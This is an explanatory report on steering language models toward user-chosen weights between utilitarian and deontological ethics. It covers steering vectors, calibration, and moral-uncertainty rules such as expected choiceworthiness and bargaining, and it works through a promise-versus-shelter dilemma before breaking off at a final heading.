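# Steering language models toward user-specified weights over competing ethical theories

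## The request, the two theories and the parts of a model involved

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these programs for moral advice, and Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, cite Krügel and colleagues' finding that a model's moral advice influences its readers' judgments. What a model advises depends partly on the ethical framework, or moral theory, behind the answer, which is an account of what makes acts right or wrong. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, call utilitarianism and deontology the canonical pair of ethical frameworks. Roughly, a utilitarian judges an act by the good and harm it causes, and a deontologist by the duties it fulfils or breaches.

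Some users may want a model to reason purely in one of these ways. Others may want a mixture, say 70 percent utilitarian and 30 percent deontological, and may want the answers to change when they change the numbers. Steering a model toward user-specified weights means making it accept those weights and write answers that follow them. Yuan and colleagues have in mind personal assistants that respect a user's values and social-science simulations in which a model stands in for people with different moral outlooks.

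### A promise and a shelter

Suppose you promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Thursday, the manager of a local shelter calls and asks you to come in on Saturday because she is short of staff. You can keep the promise (option A), go to the shelter (option B), or split the day between the two (option C).

A utilitarian compares how everyone affected would fare under each option. If you stay away, your friend has a harder day, perhaps has to pay for help, and trusts you a little less. If you go to the shelter, the people who depend on it get care they would otherwise miss. To a utilitarian, the promise matters only through its effects. The utilitarian will probably choose B if your friend has three cousins coming with a van, A if she has nobody else and the manager has other volunteers to call, and C if the first few hours at each place provide most of the benefit.

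A deontologist starts from what has already happened. You promised to help your friend, so you owe her that help, and you promised the shelter nothing. The shelter's need is a real reason to act, but it does not cancel your obligation, so the deontologist chooses A even if B would do somewhat more good. Option C breaks half the promise unless your friend agrees to it, and you can ask her.

So the two theories agree on some versions of the facts. If your friend has nobody and the shelter has other volunteers, the utilitarian chooses A because it produces the most welfare, and the deontologist chooses it because you promised. Xu and Sun give a similar case, in which neither a Kantian nor a utilitarian is willing to lie to a friend. The Kantian objects that deceiving people treats them as mere tools, and the utilitarian expects the lie to do more harm than good. They disagree once a lie would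 save somebody's life. In the Saturday case, much less is enough to make them disagree. If the shelter's need grows until B produces slightly more happiness overall than A, the deontologist stays with A, but the classic utilitarian must switch to B, a consequence that the philosopher W. D. Ross used in 1930 as an objection to utilitarianism.

This makes it necessary to separate an answer's verdict (the act it recommends or the judgment it passes) from its reasons. Someone who checks only verdicts often cannot tell which framework a model applied. The same problem arises outside moral philosophy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models making decisions under organisations' policies, reports that in one domain, models with similar output accuracy had very different scores for following the intended process.

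### The two theories more exactly

Most of the research uses the version called act utilitarianism. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu, Lee and colleagues for testing moral reasoning in language models, defines it as the view that the right action in any situation is the available one that produces the largest surplus of good consequences over bad, counting the welfare of everyone affected equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, a classic utilitarian agrees that breaking a promise is usually wrong, but because of its future effects on other people rather than because the promise was made.

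Utilitarians disagree about nearly every part of that definition. Hedonists count pleasure and pain, whereas preference utilitarians count whether people get what they want. Some judge an act by its actual consequences and others by those the agent could expect. These differ if, for example, you go to the shelter on Saturday and find that two other volunteers have turned up. Rule utilitarians judge an act by whether it follows a rule and justify the rule by its benefits, so they may well tell you to keep the promise. Even act utilitarians rarely recommend calculating the consequences before every decision. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all treated the principle of utility as the standard that makes acts right, but allowed people to decide by other means. *Types of Utilitarianism*, an introductory page on utilitarianism.net, adds that act utilitarians think it important to be strongly committed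 to familiar moral rules. An orthodox utilitarian could therefore tell you to keep your promises as a matter of habit.

Deontologists hold that something other than consequences can determine whether a choice is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), on the most familiar accounts some choices are forbidden no matter how good their effects are. In Kantian deontology, named after Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), whether a choice is forbidden depends on the principle the person acts on, which Kant called a maxim. Kant's supreme moral principle, the categorical imperative, has several formulations, two of which apply to promises.

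Under the universal-law formulation, you may act only on a maxim that you could will everyone to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* reconstructs Kant's own example of someone who needs money and plans to promise repayment without meaning it. If everybody, by a law of nature, deceived others whenever it was to their advantage, nobody would take anyone's word, so no practice of promising could exist. But the plan needs that practice to work. The person would have to conceive of a world that both contains promises and cannot contain them, and so may never act on the maxim.

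Kant's example is a promise made in bad faith, but you meant yours. A Kantian can apply the same test to "I break my word whenever something more useful turns up", though the contradiction is less clear, because people might keep making promises with that exception understood. The Humanity Formula, which forbids treating a person merely as a means, seems to give a more direct argument against breaking the promise. Your friend planned her day around it, and dropping her without asking disregards her as someone with plans of her own. Kantians also distinguish strict ("perfect") duties, such as the duty not to make lying promises, from "imperfect" duties, which leave room for choice. The duty to help others is imperfect and binds us only "sometimes and to some extent", so the shelter's claim on this particular Saturday is weaker.

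Deontology also has rival versions. Agent-centred theorists stress that this is *your* promise and *your* friend, even if neglecting her would let you do more for other people's friends. Patient-centred theorists start from the rights of the person acted upon, especially the right not to be used without consent. Contractualists look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each version can draw on some part of Kant's ethics. Deontologists also disagree about how far any such duty yields when the stakes are very high.

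The one-line definitions in machine-learning papers leave out much of this. Xu and Sun describe Kantian deontology as judging an act by the rule it follows and act utilitarianism as judging it by the welfare it produces. These definitions are usable, but rule utilitarians also appeal to rules, so an answer that cites a rule is not necessarily deontological. Some studies therefore give the model a full definition. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the five frameworks from *MoReBench*, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote the scoring rubrics.

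### The request in symbols

Write αU for the weight on utilitarianism and αD for the weight on deontology. A user supplies a moral question and a pair of framework weights satisfying

αU ≥ 0, αD ≥ 0, αU + αD = 1,

and the model's output should reflect the pair. The 70 percent utilitarian asks for (0.7, 0.3). Because the weights sum to one, a single number fixes both, and raising one lowers the other. The settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the pure theories. Binary control can reach only those two; graded control covers everything in between. With more than two frameworks the user gives more numbers under the same rule.

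"Reflect" needs a measure before anyone can check it. Yuan and colleagues introduce a scorer, a procedure that takes the finished text y and returns another pair (βU, βD), again non-negative and summing to one, for how utilitarian and how deontological the text turned out to be. They then look for the way of steering that minimises

E[ D(β(y), α) ],

the average distance D between the measured pair and the requested pair, taken over moral situations, settings of the weights and the texts that result. If a user asks for αU = 0.7 and the scorer returns βU = 0.6, the method has missed by 0.1. Calibration is agreement between the two numbers across the whole range of requests. A model that scores 0.9 for every request above one half and 0.1 for every request below it has a working switch and very poor calibration.

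The definition depends entirely on the scorer. One scorer might look for the name of a theory, another for the kind of reason given, and a third for the verdict. These can easily give different results in the Saturday example, where an answer can recommend keeping the promise, justify this entirely by the friend's future trust, and never use the word "utilitarian".

### Steerable pluralism and its neighbours

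Researchers usually classify this request as steerable pluralism, a term from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). The paper calls a model steerably pluralistic if, given a query and a specified attribute, its response faithfully reflects the attribute, meaning that the response is consistent with it or follows from it. Its examples of attributes include cultures, particular values and philosophical schools of thought. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation to a single user as a case of steerable pluralism. Faithfulness is the hard requirement to meet. *Whose Alignment?* takes it to mean that the model adopts the requested policy and does not merely imitate its surface, so a cost-benefit comparison with the word "duty" added would fail.

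Sorensen and colleagues separate this from two other aims also called pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer (it is named after the "Overton window", the range of political views that a public finds acceptable). Asked the Saturday question, it would set out the case for A, for B and for C, whatever the user's own moral outlook. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. If 60 people in 100 would keep the promise, 30 would go to the shelter and 10 would split the day, the model should recommend A in about 60 runs out of 100. Unlike these proportions, which describe a population, framework weights come from the user.

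A setting of 0.7 also requires more than faithfulness to one attribute. It is closer to what Sorensen and colleagues call trade-off steerability. Several objectives o₁, …, oₙ are weighted and added into one combined score, f = w₁o₁ + … + wₙoₙ. A model is steerable across a set of such scores if, for each one, the model steered to it does at least as well on it as the same model steered to any other. For example, a model set to 70/30 should do at least as well on the 70/30 score as it does when set to 30/70. Sorensen and colleagues concede that many value pluralists deny the assumption behind this, that the values can be traded off at all. Anyone who thinks that a promise and a shelter's need have no common measure has reason to reject the request itself, however well a model carries it out.

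The system in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets a user set a target value between zero and one for each of several attributes, such as care and fairness, and picks the response that best fits the profile. These attributes don't compete, so a user can ask for high care and high fairness together. Framework weights, by contrast, are shares of a fixed whole, so a user can't give both utilitarianism and deontology a weight of 0.9.

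Sorensen and colleagues also say that a framework may allow only one faithful answer to a hard moral question, even if a population remains divided on it. This seems right only once the user has specified which version of the framework to use. "Utilitarian" alone doesn't specify whether to count actual or expected consequences, and that choice can change the advice about Saturday.

### The parts of a language model

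A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "On Saturday you should keep your", it might give "promise" a probability of 0.8 and "word" 0.1. The program running the model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats the computation.

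Between input and probabilities lies a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical small model. The model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token at each layer. This is the hidden state, written h. Each layer changes it by addition:

new h = old h + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward units.

An attention head carries information between positions. At the word "her" in "help her move", one head might bring in information from "friend", several words earlier. The feed-forward units then work on one position at a time. Each unit computes a number from the hidden state, scales a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the hidden state. Since every layer adds to what it received, the hidden state is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into one score per vocabulary token,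 then converts the scores into probabilities.

Training sets the millions or billions of numbers that govern these computations. Engineers often call these numbers "weights", but this report calls them "parameters" to avoid confusion with framework weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, and it usually changes some or all of the parameters permanently. A prompt changes the input tokens but not the parameters.

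It is also possible to leave both the prompt and the parameters as they are and change the hidden states while the model writes. The simplest such edit adds a vector v, called a steering vector:

h ← h + c·v,

where the coefficient c sets the size of the push. With three numbers in place of several thousand, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0, 1, 0) and c = 1.5, the new state is (2, 0.5, 0.5). All later layers compute from the altered state, so the next-token probabilities shift, and repeating the edit at each new token shifts the whole answer.

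Researchers commonly find v by contrasting two instructions. They run the model on many dilemmas twice, once with an instruction to reason as a utilitarian and once with a neutral instruction, and record the hidden state at the same layer and position each time. For each dilemma, they subtract the neutral state from the utilitarian one, then average the differences. The result is a direction that the utilitarian instruction tends to add to the hidden state. Researchers name it after utilitarianism, but it also includes the effects of anything else that differed between the two instructions.

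Most papers write the coefficient as α, which is easy to confuse with the framework weights αU and αD. A framework weight lies between 0 and 1 and represents what the user wants. The coefficient, c, can take any value, positive or negative, and setting it to 0.7 does not make an answer 70 percent utilitarian. Yuan and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance how small a value will have an effect, how large a value will start to do damage, or how utilitarian the text will be in between.

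## What a weight of 70 percent can mean

Calibration compares the weight a user requests with a tendency in the model's output, so both must measure the same quantity. A weight of 0.7 on utilitarianism could mean a proportion of answers, a proportion of the reasons within one answer, a degree of belief or a bargaining position. A designer has to choose one of these meanings before calibrating, because the same weight leads to different advice under each.

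Scoring the options in the Saturday dilemma shows this. Suppose the shelter is badly short of staff, your friend has some other help, and you would do most of the good at each place in your first few hours there.

| | A: keep the promise | B: go to the shelter | C: split the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Deontological score | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Philosophers call such a score the option's choiceworthiness. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020), a book on how to act when you don't know which moral theory is true, defines choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. It calls an option permissible on a theory only if no alternative scores higher. By that standard C is wrong on both theories, though it scores only slightly below the best option on each.

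### Mixing answers and mixing reasons

The simplest procedure is to pick one framework at random for each answer, choosing utilitarianism with probability 0.7, and reason entirely within it. Out of 100 answers, about 70 recommend B, about 30 recommend A, and none recommends C. Anyone can check this by counting, and the proportions change with the requested weight, so a request for 0.6 gives B about 60 times. But a user who asks once gets an answer based on only one framework, and may get the opposite recommendation on asking again.

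Always recommending option C would also be better here than sampling, because it matches sampling's average utilitarian score and doubles its average deontological score. Sampling averages 0.7 × 10 = 7 on the utilitarian scale and 0.3 × 10 = 3 on the deontological scale, while C scores 7 and 6.

Sometimes a designer can instead divide what is at stake in proportion to the weights. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money among charities in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend each one. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. With a weight of 70 percent, a ten-hour Saturday would become seven hours at the shelter and three with your friend. This method doesn't work for choices that can't be divided, such as whether to tell a lie.

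A weight can also describe the reasons within a single answer. At 0.7, seven reasons in ten might concern welfare and three duties. Yuan and colleagues' scorer, which rates how utilitarian and how deontological a finished text is, comes closest to this reading. This reading leaves the verdict open, because an answer could contain seven sentences about the shelter's residents and your friend's costs and three about your promise, and then recommend any of the three options. It is also unclear what to count, since an answer might contain seven welfare considerations and still treat the promise as decisive. This reading seems suitable for a user who wants to see the considerations laid out in a certain proportion, but not for one who wants the weights to settle what to do on Saturday.

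### Acting on the most probable theory

Most of the philosophical literature treats the weight as a credence, or degree of belief. On this reading, the user is 70 percent confident that utilitarianism is true and 30 percent confident that deontology is. Philosophers disagree about how such a person should act.

One proposal is to follow whichever theory you find most credible. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that this rule gives consistent choices over time and never requires comparing the strength of one theory's reasons with another's. It recommends B at αU = 0.7, but also at 0.51 and 0.99, so a designer who adopts it gives users a binary choice even if they can set any weight.

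The rule's advice also depends on how you count theories. Suppose the 70 percent divides into 25 for hedonistic act utilitarianism, 25 for the preference version and 20 for rule utilitarianism, while the 30 percent stays on a single Kantian view. The Kantian view now has the largest weight, so the advice changes from B to A, although the user's confidence in utilitarianism as a whole is still 70 percent. Gustafsson and Torpman propose treating two theories as one only if you are certain that they will never give different prescriptions. Hedonistic and preference utilitarianism sometimes do, so they count as separate theories under this test.

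MacAskill and colleagues support the point with the example of a woman who gives 2 percent credence to utilitarianism and 1 percent to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. All 98 versions favor an equal distribution, but under the rule she should still follow utilitarianism. Gustafsson replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) that anyone who finds this absurd relies on one of two ideas. The first is that you should do whatever is most likely to be right, which is a different rule with its own inconsistencies. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a non-arbitrary way of counting theories after all. In steering, the user has usually grouped the theories already by naming two frameworks, so I expect this problem to matter less than in the philosophical debate.

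Ignoring how much is at stake seems to be the more serious defect. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Susan, a doctor evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters morally. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and the third is slightly wrong on both. Choosing anything but the third seems reckless, yet no rule that follows a single theory can recommend it, because no theory she takes seriously ranks it first. The same is true of Option C on Saturday.

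### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues' default rule takes the strength of each theory's reasons into account. You multiply an option's score on each theory by your credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. For two theories,

EC(x) = αU·U(x) + αD·D(x),

where U(x) and D(x) are the two scores of option x. At αU = 0.7,

EC(A) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3
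EC(B) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
EC(C) = 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.7

so B wins narrowly. To see what happens at other settings, write w for αU. The totals become 10(1 − w) for A, 10w for B and 6 + w for C. A and C tie when 10 − 10w = 6 + w, which gives w = 4/11, or about 0.364. C and B tie when 6 + w = 10w, which gives w = 2/3. The model should therefore recommend A below 0.364, C between 0.364 and 0.667, and B above that.

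The recommended act changes at only two points across the range of weights, so a user who moves the setting from 0.7 to 0.95 should see the same recommendation. A tester who expected recommendations to shift smoothly with the weight would wrongly conclude that the control had failed.

The case for this rule rests on an analogy with uncertainty about facts, where taking a probability-weighted average is the standard method. MacAskill and colleagues defend the analogy against the objection that moral theories are necessarily true or false, so they can't have a 70 percent chance of being true. They reply that the thousandth digit of π is also necessarily what it is, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. They also describe Sophie, who is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person but doesn't know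 whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If factual and moral uncertainty required different rules, she would have to find out which kind of doubt she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems an odd requirement.

The rule also interests people who want to build moral reasoning into machines. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) cites two reasons Bogosian gave in 2017 for taking moral uncertainty seriously: moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and with so many competing theories, a judgment based on any single one is unlikely to be correct.

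These arguments concern degrees of belief, but a user who asks for 70/30 may not be uncertain. She may be sure that welfare and duty both matter and that welfare matters rather more. She can still use the weighted sum, but it then expresses her own moral view, and the analogy with betting gives her no extra reason to adopt it.

### Bargaining between the theories

Another group of proposals bases the decision on what representatives of the theories would agree to. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop an idea that Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to your credence in it, so 70 utilitarians and 30 deontologists would debate what you should do on Saturday. In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, the delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance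 of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to bargain, because its delegates believe the minority's option could win.

If these delegates don't negotiate, they face a lottery with a 70 percent chance of B and a 30 percent chance of A. Its expected value is 7 on the utilitarian scale and 3 on the deontological scale, while C is worth 7 and 6. The deontologists would much prefer C and the utilitarians lose nothing by agreeing, so C is the natural deal. In general, the lottery is worth 10αU to the utilitarians, who accept C if αU is at most 0.7, and 10(1 − αU) to the deontologists, who accept C if αU is at least 0.4.

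Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the parliament with a formula. They take the Nash bargaining solution from economics and use the credences as exponents. With two theories, you choose the option that maximises

(U(x) − dU)^αU × (D(x) − dD)^αD.

The pair (dU, dD) is the disagreement point, which in ordinary bargaining is what the parties get if talks fail. If it is zero on both scales, A and B each have a product of zero, because each scores zero on one theory's scale. C has a product of 7^0.7 × 6^0.3, or about 6.7, and wins.

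C also wins at 0.05 and at 0.95. If the model must recommend a single option, every weight strictly between 0 and 1 gives C, so changing the weight within that range has no effect. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by assuming that lotteries between options are also available. With lotteries, the solution is still C alone from 0.4 to 0.7, the same range as in the parliament. Above 0.7 the solution mixes C with B. At 0.9, for example, it picks B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Below 0.4 it mixes C with A. If A and B were the only options, the solution at 0.7 would pick B with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.3. Sampling does the same, so it is defensible when no compromise is available.

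It is unclear where to put the disagreement point, since the theories don't actually negotiate and nothing happens if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the lowest available score on each theory (zero for both in this example), the result of drawing a theory at random, and something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. If the random draw is the disagreement point, the Saturday solution at 0.7 becomes a lottery with a 35 percent chance of B and 65 percent of C.

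The readings now give the following advice.

| What the weight means | Advice at αU = 0.7 | Effect of raising αU from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | B in 70 percent, A in 30 | B becomes steadily more frequent |
| Share of reasons | Any of the three | The reasons change, the verdict need not |
| Most probable theory | B | A changes to B at 0.5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | B, just ahead of C | A, then C from 0.364, then B from 0.667 |
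| Bargaining over single options, zero disagreement point | C | C at every weight between 0 and 1 |

Newberry and Ord see it as an advantage of the parliament that it finds compromises a weighted sum would miss. If C scored only 4 on each scale, its weighted sum would be 4 at every setting, while the better of A and B would never score below 5. No choice of weights or rescaling of either theory would make C win. I am less sure that the delegates would choose C, because an even lottery between A and B gives each side an expected score of 5. They would have to dislike gambling or have no lottery available.

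Parliaments can also be inconsistent. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates, and the first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A user with three equally weighted frameworks who asked about the options in pairs would get circular advice. Newberry and Ord admit that this is a major theoretical defect. It becomes less serious as the parliament considers more decisions together, since delegates can then give way on minor questions to win on important ones. A model that treats every conversation separately cannot arrange such trades.

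Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, though they say the matter is not clear-cut.

### Comparing strength across theories

Because both sets of scores run from 0 to 10, the weighted sum assumed that the gap between the deontologist's best and worst options is exactly as large as the utilitarian's, which has no basis in either theory.

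Moral theories of this kind supply at most what MacAskill and colleagues call an interval scale. The scale fixes the ratios between differences, so that C lies six tenths of the way from B to A for the deontologist, but not the size of the unit. Temperature scales are similar. A rise of 10 degrees Celsius is a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit, but if one rise is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. Deontological scores of 10, 0 and 6 therefore describe the same theory as 20, 0 and 12, or 100, 0 and 60, but they give quite different weighted sums at αU = 0.7.

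| Deontological scale | A | B | C | Winner | C wins when αU is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 7 | 6.7 | B | 0.364 and 0.667 |
| Doubled | 6 | 7 | 8.5 | C | 0.533 and 0.800 |
| Multiplied by ten | 30 | 7 | 22.9 | A | 0.851 and 0.952 |

With the user's request unchanged, doubling the deontological scale makes C win, and multiplying it by ten makes A win. A 70/30 request with the deontological scale multiplied by ten gives the same ranking as a 19/81 request on the original scales. Because a larger weight and a larger unit have the same effect in the formula, "70 percent utilitarian" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses the units.

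Gustafsson compares this to holding two currencies without an exchange rate. A rate is hard to find, for example, between total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which divides that sum by the number of people. In a town of 10,000, an act that raises everyone's well-being by one unit adds 10,000 to the total and 1 to the average. Treating one unit of each as equal would make the average view count for almost nothing, and Gustafsson finds any other rate arbitrary as well.

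MacAskill and colleagues think such comparisons often make sense. They imagine Rebecca, who is evenly split between two accounts of a good life, one based on pleasure and the other on self-realisation. She could have a life that is perfect by one standard and terrible by the other, or a life that is just short of perfect by both, with one fewer cocktail and one fewer morning of contemplation. They think she should obviously take the compromise. I agree, but the example may not do much to support their view. The compromise gives up a tiny fraction of what is available by each standard, and we can see that without knowing how many cocktails a morning of contemplation is worth.

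The problem also arises in machine learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) examine it in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards. A designer who simply added together a reward for each theory would be choosing an exchange rate between the theories, and training would build that rate into the program's behaviour. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) apply moral uncertainty with language models. If a designer asks a language model to score every option from 0 to 10 under each theory, the instruction largely equalises the theories' ranges, whether or not anyone intended that.

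Where no exchange rate is available, MacAskill and colleagues recommend different rules depending on how much information the theories provide. For theories with interval scales but no common unit, they recommend variance normalisation, which means rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean) before taking the weighted sum. On Saturday the two variances are already close, at about 17.6 and 16.9, so little changes. B still wins at 0.7, and the switching points move to 0.368 and 0.671. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten beforehand no longer affects the result, because the rescaling cancels it.

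If the theories only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues use a voting method called the Borda rule. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. The utilitarian scores are 2 for B, 0 for C and −2 for A, and the deontological scores are the reverse. At αU = 0.7, B gets 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, C gets 0 and A gets −0.8. C can never win outright in this dilemma, however good a compromise it is, because a ranking doesn't show that C is close to the top on both theories. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda rule seems to turn rankings into quantities. It treats the step from B to C as equal to the step from C to A, although a theory that only ranks options doesn't specify the size of either step.

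Under both methods, the winner also depends on which options are listed. Suppose you could help your friend in the morning and then go home, an option worth −2 to the utilitarian and 5 to the deontologist. This is worse than C on both theories, but adding it increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, so variance normalisation shrinks them, and the winner at 0.7 changes from B to C. Under the Borda rule, B still wins after this addition. But if you could also go home an hour earlier, which is slightly worse than the first addition on both theories but still better than B for the deontologist, C beats B by 2 to 1.6. A language model that drafts its own list of options could therefore change its verdict by adding a few more bad options.

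In principle, MacAskill and colleagues can avoid this by measuring variance over all possible options. Gustafsson points out that the happiness a possible option might produce has no upper limit, so the variance may be undefined for a total utilitarian. MacAskill and colleagues deal with that by weighting the possible options with a probability measure based on what a person would have believed before seeing any evidence. Gustafsson thinks it implausible that those earlier probabilities should determine what you ought to do now.

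Graded control works less well when there are only two options. If the theories disagree, variance normalisation and the Borda rule both follow whichever theory has more than half the weight, so a request for 0.7 has the same effect as a request for 0.99 in every yes-or-no dilemma. Gustafsson argues that something like this is unavoidable if you refuse to compare strength across theories, because all you then know about such a case is that two theories disagree and one is more credible.

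He also has a more general argument, which led him to give up the rule that he and Torpman had defended. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories and about to read a paper that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6, though you don't know which. You will then choose between two options. The bold option is worth 5 on the theory the paper favoured and 1 on the other, and the safe option is worth 4 on both. If you follow your favourite theory, you will choose the bold option whichever theory the paper favours. Whichever theory is true, the paper has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so this policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by that theory's standard. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4. Both theories therefore rank your policy below the safe one, and you can see this without comparing the theories with each other. The Borda rule and variance normalisation, applied to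 the options available at the time, fail in the same way.

This argument assumes that the weights are beliefs that respond to evidence. It is much weaker against a user who simply chooses 70/30 and doesn't revise it. She still needs an exchange rate between the theories if she wants to use weighted sums.

Bargaining doesn't need one, because multiplying the deontological scale by ten, with the disagreement point rescaled to match, multiplies every Nash product by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. This also means that higher stakes in a particular case cannot give a theory more influence there. If your promise had been to return a borrowed pen and the shelter's residents were in danger of freezing, but the scores kept the same proportions, the formula would still select C. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recognise the tension between avoiding comparisons and responding to the stakes,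 and it seems to me that a designer has to give up some of one to get the other.

### Duties that permit no trade

In all of the calculations so far, enough welfare can outweigh a duty. An absolute prohibition does not allow this and is hard to express with any number.

Suppose the deontologist scores killing one person to save ten at −M. At αU = 0.7, the weighted sum favours the killing whenever the utilitarian gain G satisfies 0.7G > 0.3M. With M = 1,000, the threshold is about G = 429. A larger M raises the threshold, but for any finite M, a large enough gain still overrides a prohibition that was meant to be absolute.

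An infinite score has the opposite problem. A weight of 0.01 multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity, so a user who asked for 99 percent utilitarianism would get the deontological verdict wherever the prohibition applied. When every option breaks some absolute duty, all of them score minus infinity and the sum can't rank them. Philosophers call the first result fanaticism, and it can also happen with finite scores. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. That theory might determine most of what a person did even if they gave it only a tiny credence.

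The parliament limits this, because a theory's influence depends only on its number of delegates. Thirty delegates who regard a killing as forbidden can use all their bargaining power to prevent it, but the other 70 may outvote them. Someone who believes in the prohibition would object that the parliament can permit an act that must never be done.

Some deontologists accept a threshold, so that a prohibition gives way once breaking it would prevent enough harm. This view fits framework weights rather well, because the finite score above already behaves like a threshold at G = M × αD/αU, which moves with the user's setting. With M = 1,000, the threshold is about 111 at αU = 0.9, 1,000 at an even split, and 9,000 at αU = 0.1. A user could reasonably understand the weight as setting how much good it takes to override a duty. But the value of M is still arbitrary, and anyone who believes that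 the duty has no threshold will say that the model has described a different theory from theirs.

Alternatively, the model can first remove every option that breaks an absolute duty and then use the weights to choose among the rest. This respects the deontologist's claim exactly, but the weights no longer affect the part of the decision that the user may care about most. If breaking any part of a promise were absolutely wrong, this filter would remove B and C, and the model would recommend A at every setting. The designer also has to decide when the filter applies. If it applies whenever αD is above zero, moving the setting from 0 to 0.001 changes the recommendation from B to A. If it applies even when αD is zero, a user who asks for pure utilitarianism doesn't get it. The filter also needs a rule for risk, because almost any plan carries a small chance of breaking a duty, and a model that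 removed every such plan would have almost nothing left to recommend.

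## Whether to offer graded weights, and how to obtain them from a user

A designer who has decided what a weight means can still choose not to let users set one. A switch between a utilitarian and a deontological mode is easier to build and explain than graded weights, and a short menu of described positions is not much harder than a switch. Graded weights are worth the extra work only if users, or the people a model represents, hold views between the two theories and the designer can find out where those views lie.

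### What a graded setting adds

Hardly anyone outside philosophy departments follows one ethical theory in every respect. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue that few if any laypeople are full utilitarians, and that ordinary moral thinking comes closer to a theory in some respects than in others. They add that laypeople who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract do not tend to reject the opposing deontological ones. If users could only choose one theory or the other, these people would have to give up something they believe.

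Social-science simulation gives a stronger argument for graded weights. A researcher who wants to know how opinion responds to the stakes needs simulated people with intermediate positions, unless the real population contains none. With only a switch, the researcher could represent a divided population by setting half of the simulated people to each theory. In the Saturday dilemma, fifty utilitarians would then go to the shelter (B) and fifty deontologists would keep the promise (A). If all 100 people instead weighted the theories equally and maximised expected choiceworthiness, they would all split the day (C). If the good you could do at the shelter tripled, the people with mixed views would all move to B, which would total 15 against 13.5 for C, while the population of pure cases would stay evenly split between A and B.

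Bounded weights also partly answer Yuan and colleagues' complaint about the open-ended steering coefficient. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2024) gave users a slider from −100 to 100 for a steering vector and mapped its position to the range of coefficients that the model could take without producing garbled text. That range differed between models. A designer can put bounded labels on any coefficient this way. The labels save the user from searching for a workable range, but they don't calibrate the output.

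A graded control also lets a user make a small change and look at the result. In a single dilemma, the advice may not change between switching points, so the benefit appears over a batch of cases. A user could compare the advice on twenty dilemmas at 0.6 and at 0.7, then read the few on which it differs. This takes little compute in Adams and colleagues' system, because the model scores each response once and the program can match the stored scores to any new target without running the model again.

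### Two inclinations that vary separately

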